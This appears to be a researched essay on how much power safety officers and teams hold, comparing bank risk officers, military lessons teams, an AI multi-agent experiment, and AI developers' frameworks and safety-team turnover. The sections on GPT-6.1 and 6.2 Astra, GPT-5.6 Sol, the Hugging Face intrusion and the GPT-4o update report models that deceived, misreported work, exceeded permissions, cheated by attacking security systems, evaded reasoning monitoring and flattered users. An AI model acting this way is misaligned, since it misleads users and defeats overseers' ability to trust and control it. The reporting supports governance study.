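Accident reports describe a few organisations in detail, but the financial crisis of 2007–2008 hit many banks at once, which makes it possible to compare their reporting lines. Most large banks have a chief risk officer, who oversees the staff measuring how much the bank could lose. Some of these officers report to the chief executive and others to the board of directors.

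Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that American banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board performed significantly better in the crisis. They had higher returns on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' capital, and higher returns to investors who held their shares throughout the crisis, which mostly meant smaller losses. Features that usually count as good governance, such as a more independent board, had no clear link with performance or were associated with worse results, possibly because a board acting purely for shareholders may welcome risk while profits are rising.

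In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at about 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. The index took into account whether the risk officer was an executive and among the company's five highest-paid people, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. They measured "tail risk" as the average fall in a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a stronger risk function in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

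This timing makes it less likely that good results simply allowed banks to spend more on risk staff, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. A cautious chief executive may both avoid risky loans and appoint a powerful risk officer, and the bank would then do well in a crisis even if the officer achieved nothing.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 50 cautious banks, whose shares fall by 20% in a crisis, and 50 bold ones, whose shares fall by 40%. Forty of the cautious banks have a strong risk function, but only ten of the bold ones do. Suppose also that the risk functions have no effect. Shares in the 50 banks with a strong function still fall by an average of 24%, compared with 36% for the others. A researcher who can't observe caution would see a 12-point advantage for strong risk functions.

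The real studies control for differences such as a bank's size, but nobody can measure caution well. Both samples also come from one country, and much of the evidence comes from one crisis. To establish cause, researchers would need cases where the risk officer's position changed for reasons unrelated to the bank's attitude to risk, such as a legal requirement that applied to only some of a group of similar banks. The studies do show that the pattern suggested by the NASA and BP cases also appears in organisations that were not selected for having had a disaster.

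Regulators have set standards for reporting lines without waiting for proof that they work. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, published *Corporate governance principles for banks* in 2015. It says the chief risk officer should have no responsibility for any business that earns revenue. The chief operating officer, the finance chief or the head of internal audit should not also serve as the risk officer, a practice known as "dual hatting". Risk officers should have unimpeded access to the board or its risk committee, which must approve their appointment or dismissal. The bank should disclose a risk officer's departure.

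These rules address the problem raised by NASA's official with four roles, and they also protect the person in the post. A chief executive who wants to remove an awkward risk officer must explain why to the board. The committee accepts that small banks may have to combine jobs, provided the duties are compatible and the checks on risk remain. National supervisors put the principles into effect, so their force varies by country.

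### Two teams for military lessons

Banks give their risk officers power over decisions the bank has yet to make. A lessons-learned team, by contrast, needs to get other departments to change after something has happened. *The Military as a Learning Organisation* traces such influence to control of resources, a central place in information networks and formal authority. It divides the lessons-learned process between two teams, so the people who assess evidence don't also have to force busy departments to act on it.

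The article's "high-level review team" observes and analyses problems, and decides which branch should carry out each remedy. It also weighs the benefit of acting against the money and time it would take, so its members need enough seniority to make such judgements.

A "cross-functional team" then takes over. Its members are the heads of the main areas of military activity, such as training or equipment. They endorse the analysis, formally assign the remedy, and make sure the responsible branch prepares a plan and reports on its progress. They oversee the work until validation is complete. For lessons that involve more than one service, the most senior military leaders should take part.

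In the helicopter example, this design would put the head of the medical branch on the team that assigned the new form. The branch head would then have to explain any delay to colleagues of equal rank. The design would also have suited the Australian headquarters described earlier, where work on the most important problems stalled because it required several organisations to cooperate.

The article recommends separate but closely linked processes for the army, navy and air force, rather than one central office, because each service would probably see a single process as an outsider. It also argues that responsibility for a lesson should go to whichever authority has the money, expertise and staff to fix the problem. Otherwise leaders can't fairly hold anyone to account for failing to act.

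The cross-functional team has power because the people who approve remedies also run the departments that must pay for them. This also creates the main risk, which is that they may quietly agree not to burden one another. The article recommends including outsiders, particularly senior academics with enough standing to contradict a general. This might help, although an outside member with no budget has little to bargain with.

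The design is an "ideal type", a model of how the process would work if everyone behaved rationally. It draws on research about businesses and armies and on interviews with British and German personnel. No army in the article has tested the two teams against a simpler arrangement.

### A safety lead among AI agents

Researchers can't easily assign different structures to armies or space agencies and compare their accident rates, but they can do something similar with groups of AI agents, which are AI models that can carry out tasks with tools such as a file system. Earlier work had found that a group of agents sometimes makes less safe choices than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happens and which changes to the group would help.

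The ordinary team consisted of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided a software task into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The programmers couldn't message one another. In one task, the team built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, at an average cost of at least $1,445. The team couldn't meet both goals and had to choose between them. The other main task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many readers but contain little misinformation, and those goals conflicted too.

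The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic. In some runs, the project manager had to name one programmer as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. In other runs, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the average change in the safety score compared with the ordinary team, in percentage points. The score for sepsis is the share of cases caught, and the score for news is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

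| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| One agent working alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |

On the sepsis task, naming a lead was alone enough to bring the average team up to the level of a single agent. On the news task, it had almost no effect unless the team also had the document. Results varied greatly between models. A lead raised the sepsis score by 79 points with the most capable model, Mythos Preview, but made no real difference with the oldest, Opus 4.1, whose ordinary teams already scored close to a single agent.

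Several other changes did not reliably help. These included having agents review one another's work (even with instructions to look for safety problems), telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety, and requiring programmers to pass concerns up to the project manager.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. Those that did discover it were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted statistically for 76% of the lead's benefit on the sepsis task, but explained little on the news task. This part of the analysis is weaker than the rest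 because the researchers randomly assigned the structures but only observed the behaviour.

A third set of tests used groups of eleven or twelve agents that wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead that had authority over the team and sat outside the normal chain of delegation raised the ethical quality of the proposals above that of proposals by a single agent. Another AI model scored the proposals.

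Random assignment gives this experiment an advantage over the evidence from NASA, BP and the banks, since the safer teams can't have chosen their own structure. The experiment is still weak evidence about human organisations. All the agents came from one company's models, and every member of a team ran on the same model. Because the two goals conflicted, a higher safety score normally meant a worse business result, which a real company might refuse to accept. The safety lead could also rewrite anyone's work immediately, a power that few safety officers have.

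The agents had no careers to protect either. The project manager appointed a lead because the instructions required it, and had no reason to cut the lead's budget, choose a more agreeable lead next time, or reassign the lead to meet a launch date. Human groups also suffer from diffusion of responsibility, so the experiment gives some reason to think that a safety lead needs to be one named person with authority over the whole product. But the experiment did not include the financial dependence that the Columbia board blamed for the weakness of NASA's safety staff.

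## What safety teams at AI developers may decide

In the experiment with AI agents, the safety lead could change any file in the program. Safety staff at the large AI developers have much less power. They test a new model and advise on its release, but executives usually make the decision. The companies' written procedures differ in how much the advice counts, who appoints the advisers and who can reverse the decision.

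### One release at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates its own improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A "High" model would significantly increase an existing danger, while a "Critical" model could create an unprecedented one. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

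Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Staff first establish whether the company's safety framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but an update to an older model can be a borderline case. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), makes the final decision in such cases.

Staff then run automated tests. For each test, the company has already set a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to SAG in a Capabilities Report. SAG doesn't have to go by the scores alone. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.

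If the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend changes. It is supposed to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

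The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. They may also decide without SAG, which under the framework cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

| Step | Who acts | Force of SAG's view |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling on whether the framework covers a borderline case | SAG | Binding |
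| Judging whether the model has reached a threshold | SAG, using the staff's report | Leads to a recommendation |
| Judging whether the safeguards are good enough | SAG, using the staff's report | Leads to a recommendation |
| Releasing the model | Chief executive or designee | Advisory, and they can decide without it |
| Reversing the decision | Board | SAG has no formal role |

So SAG can make sure that a model goes through the review, but it can't keep the model off the market. Its members also depend on the company leaders they advise, who appoint them and their chair for one-year terms and decide how much money and staff the whole process gets. A member who advises an executive against a launch may later that year need that executive's approval to stay on. Under the Basel Committee's principles, by contrast, a bank's board must approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk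 officer.

One argument for keeping SAG advisory is that a committee that can block a launch can also block it by failing to reach a decision. Another is that the chief executive answers for the whole company. The procedure also gives some protection against quiet overruling, since employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases too, but not to disclose whether SAG disagreed. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a recommendation from the *AI Safety Index*'s expert panel that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override SAG.

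#### A second framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law and published in May 2026, appears to set a firmer rule, under which OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough protection. For the details of how to decide what is acceptable, the document refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive therefore can't openly release a model that the company considers too dangerous, but has the final say on whether it is too dangerous.

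The acceptable level can also change. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

SAG, the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness can propose changes to the newer document, as can several executives. The legal department runs the process, and important changes go to the board's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. None of the safety staff can veto a change that weakens the rules.

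### Checks before training and internal use

Most of this procedure concerns release, but a model can do harm before then. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said that people couldn't proceed with their work until the training runs met the requirements, however long that took.

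OpenAI has since added permanent checks:

- A model must pass a "blocking" test of its alignment before staff can use it for their own work, as OpenAI explained in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra.
- Each move from research to internal use to public release requires a safety review, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
- The company thinks that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It was still working on a framework for this when it published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September.

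When people disagree or run out of time, a blocking test stops the work until someone produces the evidence, whereas an advisory committee's objection stops a launch only if an executive accepts it. Blocking tests therefore give safety staff more influence, even if they have no veto, because they no longer need to win an argument to cause a delay.

The strength of a blocking test still depends on who may waive it, which OpenAI's public description does not specify. In November the company wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with SAG, whereas in the 2025 framework SAG reviews every release within its scope. The looser wording may only reflect the larger number of decisions, most of them minor. The division of power could change again, because OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite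 Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Since July 2026 the safety department has reported to Glaese, whose job also covers research, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. He may well be right, but the arrangement resembles the one at NASA's Marshall centre before the Challenger accident. Glaese has safety in her title, unlike Marshall's director of science and engineering, but she must still settle conflicts between safety and research herself.

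### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Anthropic has given one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, more formal power than SAG has. Under the 2025 versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer had to approve training and release decisions that depended on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and shared the final decision with the chief executive. The officer also oversaw the resources for carrying out the policy and had to tell the board about serious breaches. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

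This officer may not be independent. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders and its chief science officer. A bank that followed the Basel principles could not combine such jobs. A founder can refuse a launch without fearing for their career, which few safety officers can do. However, a founder also has a large stake in the company's success, and a chief scientist may be judging models that came out of their own research.

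Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0 of the policy. The Index panel wants the company to reverse that version's retreat from earlier commitments to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Without a written pledge to point to, a safety officer who wants to halt a project has to persuade the other executives every time.

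AI companies sometimes disagree about when to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to continue. Anthropic's position could mean that it had better safeguards or was more willing to take risks. That position doesn't show what the company's safety staff had advised.

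Google DeepMind relies on committees, and its 2025 framework gave three examples that could approve the response when a model reached a warning level: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The Index panel found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and recommended an executive risk officer and a clear line of authority. A researcher who wants to stop a launch may not know which council to persuade, and each council may assume that another is dealing with the problem, much as the AI programmers without a safety lead seemed to do.

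Microsoft's and Meta's 2025 frameworks left the final decision to executives. Microsoft's executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, approved or rejected a written recommendation for each deployment. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more protection.

xAI has numbers but no clear decision. Its policy relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which is unusual among the policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But the Index panel found no procedure that connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about deployment. A model could exceed the limit without anyone having a duty to stop it. The panel also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, so it is doubtful who would raise the alarm.

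### How twelve frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the documents of twelve companies more systematically. Most of the work took place at SaferAI, a research organisation. The researchers based 65 weighted criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and supported each score with quotations and reasons.

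Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median score on the executive risk officer criterion was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because it documented such a position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it fully.

The median score for governance as a whole, which also includes board oversight, was 20%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%. This was the largest such gap among the four areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest as one explanation that AI companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet. If so, the lack of a risk officer is one of the easier weaknesses to fix, because banks have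 already defined the job.

These scores are based on companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. A company whose safety chief regularly stops launches could score 0% if its framework doesn't mention the role, while another could score 75% for carefully describing an officer who has no influence in practice. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and used their own judgement in scoring. Vague wording in the frameworks still matters, because in a dispute it favours whoever already has more power. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

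Some of the scores are probably out of date. OpenAI has added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic has replaced its policy, and Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. Meta and xAI have also published fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Index panel found that even the updated documents sometimes did not clearly state who had the authority to make decisions.

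### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users.

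The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had passed on this same point. In one set of tests for that model, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra's release too, by several weeks, while it strengthened the safeguards.

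The news reports on GPT-6.1 don't name the person who made the decision. Under the written procedure it would have been the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated. Jain gave the public explanation, which suggests that the safety department's findings were the main reason, but it doesn't show that Jain had the power to make the decision.

It also isn't clear which rule OpenAI applied. Deception and overstepping instructions are not among the three risks that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks, but the framework covers them indirectly, because good alignment is one of the safeguards that a dangerous model may need. GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and if its successor had too, poor alignment could have made the safeguards inadequate. Otherwise, OpenAI must have used a release standard that isn't in the framework.

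The decision meant that OpenAI gave up a new product shortly before its developer conference, while it was competing closely with Anthropic. A safety department with no influence probably couldn't have brought that about. But Altman had endorsed a call for slower development that same month, so he may have agreed with Jain from the start. OpenAI could also keep offering GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so a delay hurt it less than it would have hurt a company with nothing else to sell.

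One such case is only weak evidence that a safety department is strong. Suppose a strong department always gets its way, and a weak one does only when the executives already agree, which happens six times in ten. Someone who first thought OpenAI's department was equally likely to be strong or weak should now put the chance that it is strong at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%. These figures are invented, and the real evidence may be weaker still, because a company has more reason to publicise the launches it stopped than the objections it dismissed. A launch stopped against the chief executive's known wishes would be much better evidence.

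#### The next release

Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). One result in the company's safety document for the model resembles one of the earlier complaints. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

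GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, in which case the safety department held to its standard and the delay worked. Or the standard may have slipped because a second cancellation would have been harder to accept. To tell which happened, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests, the pass mark, and the date OpenAI set it. If the safety department set the pass mark before testing began, that would also protect its staff from pressure to change it afterwards.

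### When the company releases a model despite doubts

By its own account, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Automated tests had given good results, and the company went ahead because users in a trial liked the update. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubtful ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later called the release the wrong decision.

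This is only partly an example of executives overruling safety advice, because the testers weren't a safety department making a formal recommendation and hadn't identified flattery as the problem. But the case does fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of measured and unmeasured work, since the update's benefits had been measured and nobody had a test for the impression behind the testers' objection. Formal authority would have helped the testers only if they had been allowed to use it based on such an impression.

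It is harder to find out how often executives overrule SAG, because OpenAI hasn't promised to publish SAG's recommendations. The company could give the board's safety committee a written explanation each time the leadership departs from SAG's advice, and publish the number of such cases each year. The chief executive would still make the final decision. Even a total of zero could mislead, because members who depend on the leadership for reappointment may learn to recommend only what it is likely to accept.

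## Short-lived safety teams and leaders at AI developers

Safety advisers who lose an argument about one launch can try again at the next only if they still have their jobs, which has often been uncertain at OpenAI. The company has closed three safety teams since 2023, and no head of its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, has stayed in the role for ten months. The Financial Times reported that Preparedness closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

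### Four teams at OpenAI

| Team | Purpose | Started | Closed | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI much more intelligent than people | July 2023 | May 2024 | About 10 months |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work | Unclear | October 2024 | Unclear |
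| Mission Alignment | Keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values | September 2024 | February 2026 | About 16 months |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks and finding ways to limit them | October 2023 | Disputed | 33 months, if it closed in July 2026 |

The first two teams closed when their leaders left. OpenAI had given Superalignment four years to solve its problem and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time. After ten months both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had come second to "shiny products" and joined Anthropic, a competitor, to do similar research. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, left five months later because he wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI also divided his colleagues among other teams.

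Between those two closures, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, reducing the group from about 30 people to about 16. Kokotajlo had resigned in protest and was estimating from outside the company. His total probably overlaps with the exits from Superalignment, so adding the two would count some people twice.

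OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team while the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, was still at the company, so the loss of a leader can't explain this closure. OpenAI gave Achiam the new title of chief futurist and assigned the other members to different roles, as Ropek reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). Achiam left the company about five months later, in July 2026, according to Gizmodo.

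A deputy ready to take over might have kept Superalignment or AGI Readiness going, but would not have saved Mission Alignment, because the company no longer wanted a separate team. Only a rule about who may close a safety team, and on what grounds, could have protected Mission Alignment.

### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 and put Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, in charge.

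| Head | Period | Months | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | 9 | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to March 2025 | 8 | Self-described "intern" on healthcare work at OpenAI |
| No head | March 2025 to February 2026 | 10 | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 to July or August 2026 | About 6 | OpenAI's August statement names none |

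The second entry simplifies what happened. According to Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, Candela and another executive, Lilian Weng, temporarily took over together. Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* said that a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of the team's work. Someone outside Preparedness who wanted a decision from it in August 2024 might reasonably have gone to any of the three. Weng left OpenAI later that year.

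Candela stepped down about three weeks before the change became public in April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI didn't appoint a new head of Preparedness. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the Safety Advisory Group for two months, was in effect running all the governance work, including decisions about which protections a model needed.

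By December 2025 OpenAI had decided to appoint a head after all, and it advertised the job at a salary of more than half a million dollars (Fortune, 2025). The new head would lead the technical side of the *Preparedness Framework*, working out how models could cause severe harm, running the tests and setting the thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic (*OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), but about six months later he no longer had the title.

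The three terms average about 7.7 months. Scandinaro was still head on 11 July, when the journalist Jackson Chen (2026) wrote *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, but had lost the title by 18 August. Using either date as the end of his term changes the average by less than two weeks. The team had no head for about ten of the 33 months from October 2023 to July 2026.

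By comparison, members of a military lessons review team typically stay for two to three years, and the director of Naval Reactors for at least eight. A head of Preparedness who opened cases at a steady rate over 7.7 months in the job would, before leaving, see the completion of 61% of remedies that took three months, 22% of those that took six, and none that took eight or longer.

Some safety work is quick enough that turnover matters little, such as fixing a filter or repeating a test. Building a reliable test for whether a model can speed up AI research is likely to take much longer. Three people are too few to predict how long the next head will last. But after every change, a newcomer or a committee took over tests and promises that someone else had designed.

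Most of the former heads stayed at OpenAI, so the company didn't immediately lose their knowledge. Madry remained for almost two years after his reassignment, and Candela moved to another project. A successor could ask them why a threshold was set where it was, but OpenAI no longer had a senior person whose own reputation depended on whether that threshold held.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

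In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. The company described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned sale of shares to the public, and Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests".

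In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for repeating the original report in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and stated that Scandinaro's loss of the title was the only change to the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on 18 August.

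In both accounts, separate leaders are responsible for separate kinds of risk, and OpenAI continued the work. Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether the people who do this work still form one team or now belong to several teams that also do other things.

OpenAI's statement doesn't make clear whether the three leaders who report to Jain run parts of a single team, with a shared plan and a joint assessment of each new model, or separate groups that happen to have the same boss, as most groups in a company do at some level. It would help to know who writes the joint assessment, whether the researchers share a budget, and whether Jain can move someone from biology to cybersecurity without asking another manager.

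It is reasonably clear that OpenAI removed a layer of management. Before July, one person's main job was to lead the work on catastrophic risk. Afterwards, the lowest-ranking manager responsible for all of it was Jain, who also oversees OpenAI's other safety systems. This was probably more than a change of leadership, because combining the results was a large part of the head's job, but "disbandment" is probably too strong a word if the same researchers kept the same tasks.

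OpenAI evidently continued to assess catastrophic risks. In September it rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattacks, the first time it had used that level, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). However, the rating covered only one area of risk, so it is little evidence of whether anyone was looking at several together.

Many readers will have seen only the first version of the story. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states the closure as fact in its AI-generated summary. The entry predates the denial by two days. A count of closures based on headlines or databases would include this one. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

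### Safety inside model development

OpenAI has defended the wider reorganisation of its safety work since July, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and that this had made safety harder to coordinate than ever. His answer was to involve safety staff earlier. Greg Brockman, the company's president, made the same case for the August changes, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

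There is a sound argument for having safety specialists work beside the people training the model, where they will hear of new skills sooner. A separate team can spend two months examining a model at the end of a year-long build, but if a new version appears every few weeks, a team that learns about each one late will always be behind. Testing for self-improvement in particular calls for people who know how the company does its own research.

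Constantin objects that "no single team now holds the whole picture". This matters because dangers can combine. In an invented example, a biology group finds that a model can design a harmful DNA sequence but can't obtain it, because DNA manufacturers screen orders. A cyber group finds that the same model can break into mid-sized companies, which is worrying but below its threshold for the most serious rating. Neither group has tested whether the model could break into a DNA manufacturer and switch off the screening. Both groups have done their jobs properly, but nobody has been assigned to consider the two results together.

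Jain still receives reports from all the groups. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across the company, oversees the whole framework, as OpenAI set out in 2025, and the board's safety committee oversees the decisions. But overseers usually see what others have prepared. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, gave the job of preparing it to the Preparedness team, which ran tests, forecast risks, collected suggestions from other departments and combined all this in regular reports to the advisory group. If three groups now send three reports, the members of a committee have to combine them on top of their main jobs.

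A central team doesn't guarantee a complete view either. One former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures at OpenAI were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". The Preparedness team existed at the time, though it had just lost its leader. This is a single anonymous recollection, but it suggests that the company already had trouble getting a complete view before the reorganisation.

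The experiment with teams of AI agents gives the objection some support, because a single safety lead helped on the sepsis task and making every agent responsible for safety did not reliably help. OpenAI could keep its specialists inside model development and still name one person whose main job is to look for combinations of risks, which is roughly the job it advertised in December 2025. Jain may be doing this herself, but she has many other duties, and in a busy week this work is easier to postpone than a launch review.

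### Departures in 2026

An unusual number of people left around the time of the reorganisation. Agarwal and Achiam left in July. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for about two years, announced his departure the same month, and Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026).

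*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary on Heidecke's exit, counts him as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years and argues that the new reporting line matters more than the number of departures. That seems right about any single exit, but a reporting line also depends on people who know how to use it. When several leave within weeks of each other, as they did that summer, their successors have to learn the new arrangement and the old commitments at the same time.

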